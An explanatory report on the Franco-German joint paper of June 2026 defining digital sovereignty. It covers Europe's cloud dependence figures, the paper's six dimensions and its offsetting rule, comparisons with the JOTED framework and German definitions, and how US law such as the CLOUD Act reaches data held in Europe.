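# The Franco-German definition and criteria of digital sovereignty (June 2026)

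## Why France and Germany wrote a joint definition

The six-page Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty defines digital sovereignty and lists criteria for it. Roughly, a state, an authority or a company is digitally sovereign if it can choose, run and replace its own digital technology, and nobody outside can dictate the terms or switch the technology off. The German and French governments published the paper on 17 June 2026, at the start of VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. The ministers who spoke for it were Karsten Wildberger, who heads Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS), and Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for digital affairs. In the press release, BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026), Wildberger called strengthening digital sovereignty and reducing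 dependencies "das geopolitische Gebot der Stunde", the geopolitical imperative of the hour.

He also said that Germany and France want as many EU member states as possible to support the definition, and want digital sovereignty written into upcoming EU legislation. The first opportunity was a package on technological sovereignty that the European Commission had proposed on 3 June. It includes the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), a draft regulation with sovereignty rules for the cloud services that public bodies buy.

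There was also a recent example of dependence. *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (Davies, 2026), a Euronews article, reported that the United States had suspended access to the latest models of the American AI company Anthropic the week before. The suspension cannot have prompted the paper, because officials had already been working on it for months. Their concern about dependence was older and broader, and most of the figures politicians quote for it are about the cloud.

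### The dependence in figures

Cloud services are computing power, storage and software that customers rent over a network instead of owning and running them. The European Commission's communication on the June package, *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), puts EU providers' share of the EU cloud market at 29% in 2017 and 15% in 2022, with no change since. The figures come from Synergy Research Group, an American market research firm. Its *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that European providers more than tripled their cloud revenue in Europe between 2017 and 2024, while the market grew sixfold, to 61 billion euros. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of that market. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, hold 2% each.

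Synergy's figures cover all of Europe, including the United Kingdom, one of the two largest national markets, so the Commission's use of "EU" is slightly inaccurate. The figures include rented infrastructure, platforms on which customers build their own programs, and provider-hosted private clouds. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, did not expect European providers' share to change much, because American providers invest about 10 billion euros in Europe every quarter.

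The other widely used number is 264 billion euros a year, which is what the EU spends "mostly on US proprietary IT products and services", according to the Commission. It comes from *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), a study by the French economic consultancy Asterès. Cigref, an association of large French companies and public administrations that use digital technology, commissioned the study. Because trade statistics were too coarse, Asterès interviewed the chief information officers of six large companies and drew three ratios from their answers. The companies spent about 2.2% of turnover on cloud services and software, 83% of that money went to American suppliers, and 80% of the value arose in the United States. Asterès then scaled the result up to all companies in the EU and checked it against estimates of market size.

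The 264 billion figure covers less than the Commission's sentence suggests. It excludes households and public authorities, and counts only the part of companies' spending that benefits the American economy. Reversing that last step by dividing by 0.8 puts the companies' payments to American suppliers at about 330 billion. The estimate is also far larger than Synergy's figure for the entire cloud market, mainly because Asterès included software of every kind. Because it is based on six interviews, the estimate indicates an order of magnitude at best.

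Henri d'Agrain, the head of Cigref, testified under oath before a French parliamentary committee of inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Henri d'Agrain*, 2026). He defended the order of magnitude of the study's estimate but said the study's first finding was the absence of reliable data. A European company that buys American software usually buys it from the seller's European subsidiary. Legally, that is trade within the EU, and the revenue later goes to the United States as investment income, often through Ireland.

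The joint paper contains neither number. France and Germany base their economic case on the 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, and on the statistic that most digital companies in Europe have fewer than 250 employees.

### Lock-in, foreign law and open source

Buying abroad becomes a sovereignty problem when the customer cannot leave the supplier. D'Agrain told the deputies that every organisation depends on shareholders, staff and suppliers, and that this is normal.

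Lock-in means that changing provider costs too much or takes too long to be a real option. His main example was VMware, whose software all of Cigref's members used in some form when the American company Broadcom announced its takeover in 2022. He said massive price rises and one-sided licence changes followed in 2024 and 2025. A second Asterès study for Cigref, which CIO Platform Nederland's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026) summarises, surveyed 54 chief information officers. Their cloud and software costs had risen by an average of 8.7% a year over three years, and by up to 51% when a contract came up for renewal. These figures come from customers reporting on their suppliers, and prices can rise for reasons other than lock-in, but a supplier would find it hard to impose a 51% increase on a customer who could easily leave.

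Extraterritorial access is a state's legal power to demand data that a company holds abroad. D'Agrain named section 702 of the American Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows such access in secret, and China's intelligence law of 2017. The power applies to the company, so a data centre in Frankfurt or Lyon gives no protection by itself if the operator has to obey a foreign authority. Foreign law can also cut a customer off from a service, and d'Agrain pointed to recent sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court.

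Nearly every discussion of remedies includes open source software. Its licence lets anyone read, use, change and share the source code. A customer who has a dispute with one supplier can therefore hire another to maintain the same program. The European Commission's legal test for open source relies on the definition of the Open Source Initiative, which approves licences.

### From Toulon to Paris

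The political work began at the Franco-German Council of Ministers in Toulon on 29 August 2025, where the two governments adopted a joint economic agenda. According to MLex's *France, Germany issue joint economic agenda* (2025), the agenda set up eight working groups, whose subjects included digital sovereignty, and included a promise to cooperate on cloud sovereignty. Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference* quotes President Emmanuel Macron, who conceded at the time that "we are dependent when it comes to cloud technologies". The agenda also set a date for a summit.

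That summit took place in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz attended, along with Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and ministers from 23 member states. *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (Council of the European Union, 2025), a note that France and Germany sent to their partners afterwards, reports more than 900 participants. Companies pledged over 12 billion euros of investment. According to the German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*, Merz announced that the federal administration would rely more on European digital products and that the state should become an "anchor customer".

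Aline Blankertz, an economist at the anti-monopoly organisation Rebalance Now, was critical of the summit. In *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, Blankertz (2025) described a programme full of company pitches, with civil society on the margins and no room for disagreement. She also noted an awkward silence about threats from the United States. Wildberger insisted on "keeping the door open", and days earlier his government had celebrated a Google investment of 5.5 billion euros in German data centres. She did find a consensus that public buyers should favour European providers.

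A preference of that kind requires a way to decide whether a European subsidiary of an American group, or a European firm that resells American technology, is a European provider. At the summit the two governments therefore created a joint taskforce. According to Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*, its assignments were to define what counts as a European digital service, develop indicators of sovereignty, and shape policy tools for sectors such as cloud services and AI.

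The meaning of "sovereignty" was in dispute. German administrations already used a definition from the IT Planning Council, where the federal government and the states coordinate their IT. That definition is based on the ability to shape technology, switch providers and influence them. D'Agrain holds that only a state can be sovereign and that companies should speak of resilience. He called most talk of a "sovereign cloud" intellectual laziness. In its account of the Berlin summit, the German government explained digital sovereignty largely in terms of less bureaucracy, more investment and stronger domestic suppliers. Without a common position, France and Germany would have had trouble negotiating together over a law that grades cloud services by how sovereign they are.

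Officials from the BMDS, the Federal Chancellery and the Direction générale des Entreprises, the French economy ministry's department for business policy, wrote the text. The ministry's list of members includes nobody from the Commission or another member state, which helps explain why Wildberger had to look for allies after publication.

The taskforce's assignment, or at least its name, changed along the way. As late as 9 June 2026, Newman (2026) reported in *France, Germany set to unveil joint 'European digital service' criteria* that the two countries would present a definition of a "European digital service". The document they published eight days later defines digital sovereignty and does not set the conditions under which a service counts as European.

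### A questionnaire with one free-text field

Associations gave their views late in the process. On 19 May 2026, BMDS officials discussed the draft dimensions (the six headings under which the paper groups its criteria) with interested organisations, and an online questionnaire followed. The best record of both is *Antwort auf den Fragebogen der deutsch-französischen Taskforce für die Digitale Souveränität Europas*, the reply dated 28 May 2026 from the Open Source Business Alliance (OSBA), a German industry association.

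Except in one free-text field at the end, respondents could only tick ratings such as "relevant", "rather relevant" or "cannot judge". In the questions OSBA reproduces, they rated either how relevant a dimension is or how practicable its requirements would be for the organisation and its members. One question was how practicable it would be to measure and document the value a product creates inside the EU, for instance through jobs or research. OSBA put all its comments on the substance in the free-text field.

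A rating can show the taskforce which headings are popular, but it is much less useful for judging practicability, because nobody knew at that stage how strict the requirements would be. OSBA wrote that the answer to the question on checking a company's exposure to foreign legal systems depends on the specific requirements. If a provider had to vouch for its supplier's supplier, the cost could be very high.

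OSBA used the rest of the field to dispute the framework. It wanted to keep the IT Planning Council's definition. It rated the technological capability and substitutability dimensions well above economic value creation, and warned that a policy of buying European could create new lock-in with European firms. It also asked which foreign partners would count as trustworthy. The officials had said on 19 May that they were deliberately leaving the term open for now.

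The paper came out twenty days after OSBA sent its reply. OSBA had objected to the phrase that open source "could and should" play an important role in making systems replaceable, and had demanded "must" instead. The published English text reads "can and should". The BMDS published no survey results with the paper, so outsiders cannot tell what other respondents wanted or whether their replies changed the text.

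### What the paper binds anyone to

France and Germany wrote the joint definition to give impetus and guidance to discussions and legislation at EU level. They describe the text as "of a political nature" and legally non-binding. An authority that wants to use one of the criteria in a tender still needs a basis in procurement law, and a supplier that meets all of them gains no right to a contract.

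The definition has gained a little political weight since then. At their next joint meeting, on 17 July, the two cabinets restated the common understanding and declared that they were "joining forces for the upcoming negotiations at EU level" (Franco-German Ministerial Council, 2026). This commits the two governments to working together in those negotiations, but it does not turn the criteria into rules.

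The text also does not require any member state to invest or spend additional public money. Whoever applies the criteria to public spending must follow the ordinary budget procedure and respect proportionality and cost efficiency. The many criteria that cost money, such as those on new computing infrastructure or research funding, therefore remain aims until a parliament or ministry pays for them.

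The two governments also do not want to impose any conditions on what companies buy from one another, but they offer the criteria as a voluntary toolbox companies can use to examine their own dependencies. The 264 billion euros in the Asterès study, the largest number in the debate, is entirely company spending. The paper could therefore influence this spending only indirectly, for example if public demand helped European suppliers grow until private customers chose them as well.

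The last exclusion is defence and national security. A disclaimer at the top states that these areas need their own framework and cites the EU Treaty provision that leaves national security to the member states. Two of the criteria still touch on these areas. Under the dimension on designing and using technologies, the governments call for enough skilled capacity to buy, develop and operate digital solutions, "particularly in the area of security and defence industrial key technologies". Under the dimension on substitutability, they say NATO standards could supplement open standards and interfaces.

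Neither passage brings military procurement into the paper, since the first concerns skills and the second gives an example of a standard. But they show how hard it is to draw the line when civilian and military users share the same cloud software, chips and networks. The paper has no rule on where the exclusion begins for an authority that buys for both.

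## The definition and the rule for weighing the six dimensions

In the English text that BMDS published, digital sovereignty means a "capability and capacity" to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technology, including hardware. The holder must be able to do these things independently, securely and on its own terms, so that it can act independently and have the final say over its own processes and activities. Under the definition, sovereignty should also fit the risk of each use and go together with competitive technology.

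### Five verbs and four holders

France and Germany do not explain the five verbs, so this section uses their ordinary meanings. Developing a technology means creating it, and providing it means offering it to others. Adapting it means changing it to suit one's needs, and controlling it means deciding how it runs and who has access. The words "including hardware" extend the definition to chips, because the two governments fear that a disruption in chip supply could stop production elsewhere.

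The definition joins its verbs with "and", so read literally, it would rule out every town hall in Europe, since no town hall develops processors. The definition makes more sense if different holders need different abilities. Europe as a whole needs companies and researchers who can develop and provide technology, while a single authority mainly needs to use, adapt and control it. The paper supports this reading by treating each member state's sovereignty as inseparable from Europe's, but it does not specify which verbs apply to which holders. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the definition whether Europe's weak chip industry should count against a town's choice of email software.

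The definition covers four kinds of holder: the EU, a state, an administration and a private organisation. It leaves out individuals, whom several earlier definitions include. The member states' *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* of November 2025, for instance, covers individuals, businesses and institutions. The joint paper covers individuals only through its criteria, such as those on citizens' basic digital skills and on involving workers' representatives when an employer introduces new technology.

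The definition includes private organisations, whereas Cigref, the association of large French technology users, reserves sovereignty for states. Stéfane Fermigier, co-president of the CNLL, which represents French free-software companies, welcomes their inclusion. In *Commentaire — Sur le Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), published on the same day as the paper, he argues that companies account for most digital activity in both countries, so a definition without them would miss most of the relevant decisions. According to Fermigier, Cigref has told the CNLL that its own members consider the paper's ideas irrelevant to them.

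Fermigier replies that most of the 264 billion euros in the Asterès study comes from the budgets of Cigref's members. That cannot be right, because the figure covers companies across the EU and Cigref represents only large French organisations. But much does depend on what companies buy, as he argues more generally. In practice, the dispute over whether to call the aim sovereignty or resilience is mostly about words, because a company that wants to be able to leave a supplier has the same work to do either way.

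### The final say, risk and competitiveness

Final decision-making authority is the most demanding part of the definition. A public body has this authority if no supplier or foreign government can overrule it on its own processes, for example on whether a service keeps running or who may read a file. Because the phrase concerns processes and not ownership of the technology, a public body can rent software and still have the final say, provided it can replace the supplier or carry on without it. A contractual promise is weaker protection, because a foreign government may order the supplier to break it.

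The second sentence of the definition ties sovereignty to the risks of each application and calls for "technologically and economically competitive solutions". The third calls for international benchmarking and an ambition to lead. The two governments later add that European users should keep their access to state-of-the-art technology. This conflicts with independence whenever the best product comes from a third country. A buyer can then cite the passage on state-of-the-art technology to justify choosing an American service, or the passage on independence to justify choosing a weaker European one.

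The governments propose to cooperate with trusted international partners. Le Monde Informatique's *Le couple franco-allemand s'accorde sur la souveraineté numérique* describes this as an important concession to the German approach. The partners have to meet "our requirements for digital sovereignty". This condition is hard to apply because the governments' paper does not set a threshold for meeting them.

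### The six dimensions

The paper turns the definition into six dimensions in three categories:

| Category | Dimension | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 1. Capability to implement and enforce | Making one's own conditions stick by legal, economic and political means |
| Foundational | 2. Capability to design, deploy and use technologies | Research, skills and the ability to put technology to work |
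| Economic | 3. Economic value creation | Jobs, research and suppliers in the EU |
| Technical and systemic | 4. Protection of data | Safeguards for the most sensitive data |
| Technical and systemic | 5. Substitutability and interoperability | Changing provider or technology within reasonable time and cost |
| Technical and systemic | 6. Infrastructure resilience | Trustworthy infrastructure under domestic control |

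The label "foundational" suggests that the first two dimensions come before the others, but the paper attaches no consequence to the label and, in particular, does not require a provider to pass those two first.

Across the six dimensions, the governments distinguish a defensive side from a proactive one. The defensive side is protecting against outside coercion and safeguarding strategic assets and sensitive data. The proactive side is building up research, education and European suppliers. The distinction matters for any assessment because much of the proactive side describes Europe rather than a product. For example, the criteria include whether Europe has enough venture capital and access to satellites, which an authority cannot sensibly ask a cloud provider in the way it can ask who owns the company.

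### The German definition and the Commission's

The Franco-German wording most closely resembles the definition that German administrations already used. FITKO's *Strategie zur Stärkung der Digitalen Souveränität für die IT der Öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2021), the strategy paper behind the IT Planning Council's approach, defines digital sovereignty as the abilities and opportunities of individuals and institutions to exercise their roles in the digital world "selbstständig, selbstbestimmt und sicher". The joint paper's "independent, self-determined and secure" is a nearly exact translation, and "capability and capacity" probably translates "Fähigkeiten und Möglichkeiten". The governments replaced "roles" with the five verbs, dropped individuals and added the final say.

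The German strategy derives three goals from its definition. The first is the ability to switch, which means that capable, proven alternatives exist and that an authority designs its systems, purchasing and staff training so that a change is affordable. The second is the ability to shape IT, which means having the skills to understand and evaluate it and, where necessary, to develop or run it. The third is influence on providers, who should accept an authority's requirements, including on licence models, future product development and the option of running software in public data centres. ÖFIT's *Digitale Souveränität*, a guide for public bodies from a German research centre for public-sector IT, gives these goals as an example of how the federal and state levels make the term concrete.

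Of the German goals, switching corresponds to the fifth dimension of the joint paper, and shaping largely to the second. Influence on providers fits less well. The first dimension is about enforcing one's conditions, but its criteria cover headquarters, ownership, disclosure and foreign access to data, not licence models or product plans. The third dimension, a product's contribution to the European economy, has no counterpart among the German goals because it does not affect whether an authority can achieve them. Of the three pillars that OSBA, the German open source association, wanted to preserve, the paper keeps two in recognisable form and weakens the other.

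Six months earlier, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, published *Open but Not Powerless* (2025). It defines EU digital sovereignty as the EU's capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain while remaining open and connected to global networks". Under this definition, only the EU holds digital sovereignty. The brief divides the subject into four layers: governance; infrastructure with software and data; products and markets; and people. The people layer covers citizens' rights, skills and trust, while the joint paper has only a few criteria about citizens.

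The Joint Research Centre's definition is useful for describing what the EU wants, but an authority could hardly use it to choose between two bids, because it contains no test of who owns a provider and doesn't mention the final say. EU institutions still use it, however. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, uses it to explain digital sovereignty in its account of CADA, the draft law the joint paper was meant to influence. The briefing's latest version dates from 18 November, five months after France and Germany published their own definition.

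### Does the paper follow JOTED?

Fermigier traces the paper's structure to a third source, JOTED, which stands for jurisdiction, operational, technical, economic and data sovereignty. He says the paper takes over these five dimensions almost unchanged and adds a sixth, substitutability, which JOTED had included under its technical dimension. Fermigier proposed JOTED himself, so he has an interest in this claim.

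Fermigier's first version, *Drafting European Sovereignty Criteria for Software and Digital Systems* (September 2024), suggested legal, operational, technological, economic and cultural criteria, the last of which included support for European languages and time zones. He wanted voluntary guidelines and warned against a simple compliance checklist. A year later, EuroStack, an industry initiative that campaigns for European technology, turned the scheme into a proposal for binding law in *A Proposed Framework for a "Buy European" Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025). This version dropped culture, made data a separate dimension and set hard requirements.

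The two lists compare as follows:

| JOTED | Closest match in the joint paper | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Dimension 1 | JOTED requires European majority control; the joint paper asks for disclosure of ownership shares and also accepts trusted partner states |
| Operational | Parts of dimensions 3 and 6 | JOTED requires all staff with privileged access to live and work in Europe; the joint paper treats staff location as a possible indicator |
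| Technical | Dimension 5 | JOTED requires source code that customers or a trusted third party can inspect; the joint paper asks for a list of software components |
| Economic | Dimension 3 | JOTED requires more than half of research and development to be in Europe; the joint paper sets no figure |
| Data | Dimension 4 | JOTED requires all customer data to stay in Europe; the joint paper asks the Commission to define standards |

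Four of the five JOTED dimensions have a clear counterpart in the joint paper. The joint paper splits the subject of the fifth, the operational dimension, across two dimensions and leaves out most of its rules. Fermigier's count of five old dimensions and one new one is also wrong. Substitutability corresponds to JOTED's technical dimension, so it is not new. The new dimension is the second, on research, skills and start-ups, which is closer to the German "ability to shape". JOTED also does not cover energy supply or satellites, which both fall under the sixth dimension.

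This overlap does not prove that the taskforce copied anything. The joint paper does not cite JOTED, and other bodies have arrived at similar headings. EuroStack's *More Sovereignty Measurements…Towards a Meta-Framework?* (2026), which Fermigier co-wrote, finds that the six pillars of a framework from Germany's cybersecurity agency also correspond closely to JOTED, apart from the economic dimension.

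The biggest difference is that JOTED ranks the dimensions. France and Germany took over many of its subjects but not this order. Under JOTED, a provider first has to pass every jurisdiction test or be excluded. It then has to reach minimum levels for technology, operations and data, which the buyer sets according to how sensitive the contract is. Economic contribution comes last and helps decide between providers that have passed everything else.

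### How the weighing is supposed to work

The joint paper's rules for using the dimensions take up three paragraphs under the heading "Application logic". There are three of them.

Sovereignty should count for more, and requirements should be stricter, where a failure or a leak would do serious damage. A town might accept almost any provider for its events calendar but very few for its register of residents. The governments want to apply this grading to groups of products and services and, where necessary, to individual components. The town could then use ordinary software for the register's appointment page and set strict requirements for the database behind it.

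The framework is "modular and scalable", and its dimensions can have different weights depending on the context. For the register of residents, data protection would presumably weigh more than jobs in the EU, while for a research programme the reverse might be true.

A good result in one dimension can compensate for a weak one in another, "depending on the context". The governments justify this as a nuanced and pragmatic method of assessment that also supports competitiveness.

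The text also mentions a "potential accumulation" of dimensions, which could mean adding up points or requiring a provider to satisfy several dimensions at once. The two readings lead to very different results, and the paper does not specify which one is meant.

The definition has no scores, weights or thresholds, and it does not specify who should carry out the assessment. Two authorities could therefore apply it correctly to the same service and reach opposite conclusions. Counting criteria would not solve this, because the dimensions differ in length. The second has eight bullet points, while data protection has only a one-paragraph request for the Commission to act. Some subjects also appear more than once. Foreign access to data, for example, is covered in both the first and fourth dimensions, so a provider with an American parent company could be marked down twice for the same fact.

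### An invented example

The following example and its scores are invented. Suppose an authority compares three cloud providers by scoring each from 0 to 4 on the six dimensions. The joint paper does not use such scores. A is a European-owned operator that runs licensed US software. B is a US-owned provider with data centres in the EU. C is a European provider that uses open source software.

| | A | B | C |
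|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Implement and enforce | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2. Design, deploy and use | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Economic value creation | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Protection of data | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Substitutability | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 6. Infrastructure resilience | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average, equal weights** | **2.33** | **2.5** | **3.33** |
| **Average, dimensions 1 and 4 tripled** | **2.6** | **2.1** | **3.4** |

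With equal weights, the American-owned provider B scores higher than the European-owned A, because its large data centres and its European jobs make up for its owner having to obey a foreign government. If the authority triples the weight of the first and fourth dimensions because it handles sensitive data, A overtakes B. A moves ahead as soon as these two dimensions count more than one and a third times as much as each of the others. A small change in the weights can therefore decide which provider ranks first, and the paper offers no guidance on how to set them.

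C leads under both sets of weights. B would overtake it only if infrastructure counted more than three and a half times as much as each of the other dimensions. A buyer that needs a very large computing cluster might reasonably give infrastructure that much weight.

With a floor, a high score in one dimension cannot make up for a low score in another. If the authority requires at least 2 in every dimension, A fails on substitutability, B fails on enforcement, and only C remains. If it raises the floor to 3, C also fails, on infrastructure, and no provider remains.

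### The charge of "sovereignty washing"

Sovereignty washing means selling a service as sovereign although a foreign company or government still has decisive power over it. Fermigier thinks the offsetting rule would allow this. In his view, Bleu and S3NS, two French cloud ventures that run on American technology, would pass because a good European economic score could make up for a jurisdictional dependence.

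The example supports his point about the arithmetic. B has the profile he describes, with a 1 for enforcement and higher scores for economic contribution and infrastructure. Under equal weights, it beats a European-owned competitor and would win a tender without C. An authority that published only the averages would hide the reason for concern.

But the two ventures he names look more like A than B. A's worst mark is for substitutability, because it depends on a single American software supplier. A floor of 2 for the first dimension alone would exclude B but keep A. JOTED's own gate would probably exclude A too, but only because it also covers licences that a foreign government could use to disrupt the service. A test based only on the location of the parent company's headquarters would let A through, so removing offsetting is not enough to prevent sovereignty washing.

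The free-software associations disagree about which criterion should be a gate. Fermigier and EuroStack would choose jurisdiction. OSBA argues that sovereignty depends on control, not location, so a provider from outside Europe can be sovereign if customers can inspect and control the source code. It also wants open source to be compulsory in public purchasing, with reasons required for any exception. EuroStack's gate would exclude some of the providers that OSBA wants to keep. In the example, a floor of 2 for substitutability alone would exclude A and keep B, while a floor for the first dimension does the opposite.

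There is a reasonable case for offsetting. An events calendar does not need the protection of a population register, and a rule that required top scores on every dimension would treat them alike. Each additional minimum also adds cost, because it reduces the number of bidders and has to be checked, possibly far down the supply chain. Small European providers can fail minimums too, as C does when the minimum rises to 3. Strict minimums can also cut users off from the best technology in fields where Europe has no equivalent, which the definition is meant to avoid.

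The German strategy of 2021 already contained a similar idea. It treats switching suppliers, helping to shape a product and commissioning a provider as alternative ways to deal with a dependency, with the choice or combination depending on the situation. An authority that cannot switch suppliers may still be able to run the software itself.

Industry reactions to the joint paper were similar. The German internet industry association eco (2026) rejected blanket rules on country of origin. Gaia-X, a European initiative for common rules on sharing data and cloud services, welcomed the idea that requirements should vary with the sensitivity of a use. But neither position requires offsetting. eco wants providers to meet specific requirements on security, data protection and transparency, and customers to have a real option to switch. An authority could make each of these a minimum requirement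 without considering a provider's country of origin.

Fermigier's objection is therefore strongest for high-risk uses. If a foreign government can read an authority's most sensitive files or have its service switched off, jobs in Europe do nothing to reduce that danger. Jobs are a different kind of benefit, so a score that adds them to protection against that danger has little meaning. The objection is much weaker for low-risk uses, and JOTED lets buyers vary most of its minimums with the sensitivity of the contract. EuroStack also concedes that the transition to sovereign systems will need some flexibility.

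The two methods can be combined by setting minimums for the dangers that matter most in a given use and weighing the dimensions freely once those are met. The Commission's scoring system for cloud purchases already works roughly like this. The joint paper also permits it, since strengths "can" compensate for weaknesses but need not, depending on the context. But the paper does not require a minimum even for the most critical uses, so an authority that wants to buy from B can do so while fully following the application logic.

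## Ownership, foreign law and sensitive data

In the invented example, the American-owned provider B got its worst mark for enforcement because its parent company has to obey a foreign government. That mark is based on criteria from the first dimension, the capability to implement and enforce. The fourth dimension, protection of data, concerns the files that such a government might want to read.

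### The seven enforcement criteria

Under the first dimension, France and Germany list measures that would help the EU, its member states and other users enforce their own conditions. Some measures concern providers, and others are tasks for legislators or standards bodies. In the text BMDS published, all of them are subject to the EU's trade commitments, especially its free trade agreements.

| Criterion | Who would mainly have to act | What the governments leave open |
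|---|---|---|
| Top-holding company has its headquarters in the EU or, under risk-based conditions, in a trusted partner state | Buyer | Which conditions and which states |
| Compliance with EU law | Provider | What happens when foreign law demands the opposite |
| Disclosure of ownership shares, including subcontractors | Provider | How much foreign ownership is too much |
| Disclosure of economic, legal and technical dependencies on third countries | Provider | How far down the supply chain, and what counts as a business secret |
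| Legal and technical limits on extraterritorial access | Legislators and providers | Which access is "critical to sovereignty" |
| Means to investigate and prosecute attackers | Legislators and police | How to get evidence held abroad |
| International rules and standards, particularly open source standards | Standards bodies | Which standards |

The first criterion concerns the headquarters of the top-holding company, which is the company at the top of a provider's chain of ownership. An American group therefore cannot satisfy it by founding a subsidiary in Dublin or Munich. A company based in Amsterdam can satisfy it even if American funds own most of its shares, as long as none of them controls it. The disclosure of ownership shares would reveal this, and the buyer would then have to decide whether it matters.

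Ownership can also change during a contract. Propp (2026) reports in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* that the Dutch government blocked an American company's takeover of the firm that operates the national ID system, and cited American law on access to data as a reason. In France, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI assesses every foreign investment in a French cybersecurity company, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026), the record of a hearing on 30 April. Its director general, Vincent Strubel, testified that when a deal falls below the legal thresholds, the agency can only raise the alarm. An authority signing a long contract would therefore be wise to include a right to leave if the provider's owner changes.

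Providers can disclose only the dependencies they know about. Strubel said that neither the French state nor companies have a complete map of their software, and that it is easier to trace a sausage back to the pig than to find out where a program comes from. OSBA, the German open source association, wants high requirements in this dimension, but also wants contracts to pay providers for checking their supply chains. The exception for business secrets may well cover the terms on which a European provider licenses American software, which are what a buyer would most need to see.

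The criteria on extraterritorial access and on prosecution are hard to reconcile. Police who pursue an attacker often need data that a company holds in another country. Propp points out that Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain are among the member states that can compel companies to produce such evidence. Some European governments therefore have powers much like the American ones they object to. The joint paper would restrict only access that is "critical to sovereignty". That wording leaves room for ordinary police cooperation, but an assessor has to guess which access counts as critical.

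### How an American order reaches data in Europe

According to Propp, the European Commission sees two legal risks in depending on American cloud providers. American authorities can demand European data under the CLOUD Act, and American sanctions can require a provider to cut off a customer, a risk known as the "kill switch".

In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about Microsoft data in Ireland that American warrants reached only data stored in the United States. Congress removed that limit in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act. The US Department of Justice maintains that the act restored earlier practice and gave investigators no new authority. The department adds that the Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires all its members to have the same power over providers on their own territory.

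In a set of questions and answers for the Cross-Border Data Forum, Swire and Daskal, two American specialists in data law, explain how the procedure works:

1. Investigators obtain an order that fits the type of data. For the content of emails or stored documents, they need a warrant. A judge must find probable cause that a specific crime has taken place and that the account contains evidence of it. For basic information about a subscriber, a subpoena is enough.
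2. They serve the order on the cloud provider, not on the customer. An American court must have jurisdiction over that provider.
3. The provider has to produce whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data.
4. The provider either complies or asks a court to cancel the order, for instance because it is unlawful, unduly burdensome or in conflict with another country's law.

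A European data centre gives so little protection because of the word "control". In a 2025 legal opinion for the German interior ministry, the Universität zu Köln concluded that American courts interpret it broadly. A company has control if a manager can have the information sent over. A parent company normally has such control over its subsidiaries, so a court could order the American parent to instruct its German subsidiary to hand over data. If the parent refused, it would risk fines and criminal sanctions.

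European customers have few means of defence. The CLOUD Act gives providers an additional ground for objecting to an order, based on respect for foreign law, but only if the country concerned has an agreement with the United States. The EU and the United States began negotiating one in 2019, but the talks have stalled under the second Trump administration. Customers may not hear of an order at the time, because investigators with a warrant do not have to notify them and a court can temporarily forbid the provider to do so.

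A European headquarters does not always shield a provider from foreign law either. Swire and Daskal state that American courts have no jurisdiction over a company that operates exclusively outside the United States, but many larger European providers also want American customers. The Cologne lawyers think a European company with a branch in the United States should expect American courts to claim jurisdiction. Merely offering cloud services to Americans can be enough if the case concerns that business. The French provider OVHcloud has publicly acknowledged that it complies with the CLOUD Act and similar foreign laws, and Canadian prosecutors have ordered it to supply data in a criminal case.

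The CLOUD Act covers only criminal investigations. American intelligence services use section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which a secret court approves general categories of surveillance once a year and no judge examines individual requests. Under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order from 1981, they can also collect data abroad without the provider's help by exploiting security flaws in its systems. A provider's nationality makes no difference to that risk, so a buyer has to rely on good security.

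### Encryption and legal separation

Encryption protects data from a production order only if the provider cannot decrypt it. If a public authority encrypts an archive on its own computers and uses the cloud only for storage, the provider has nothing readable to hand over, and lawyers at the Universität zu Köln think the duty to produce the content would probably not apply. They still see a risk for American providers that deliberately block their own access to data. American procedural law requires companies to preserve evidence they can expect a court to need, and a provider that makes this impossible could face heavy fines.

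Most authorities also want to work with their data in the cloud. A program that searches a register of residents has to read the entries, so the key must be in the cloud with the data. Strubel therefore told the deputies that encryption does not protect against the CLOUD Act. This is compatible with the Cologne lawyers' assessment, because he was talking about processing and they were considering a provider that has no key. Confidential computing is meant to solve the problem by shielding data even while a program uses it, but Strubel considers it not yet reliable enough or suitable for general use. Encryption also cannot keep a service running if the supplier has to switch it off.

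Legal separation works only if it also separates control. A subsidiary under European law changes little, for the reasons the Cologne lawyers give. Moving the equipment to the customer's premises does not fully solve the problem either. Ducellier (2026), in *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local*, found the on-premises version of Microsoft's Azure cloud useful for keeping operations going but concluded that it does not resolve the exposure to American law.

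If a European company owns and runs the service and the American group only supplies the technology, the American group has no access to the data and no part in daily operations. It therefore cannot hand over the data or turn the service off from outside. French policy on sensitive data depends heavily on this arrangement.

### SecNumCloud, S3NS and Bleu

SecNumCloud is a certificate that ANSSI awards to cloud services after a long examination. Its 1,200 control points cover technical security as well as the provider's nationality, capital and governance. Foreign technology is allowed if a European provider controls it. According to Strubel, the certificate requires the cloud operator to protect customers from everybody else but does not protect them from the operator itself, which is why the operator has to be European.

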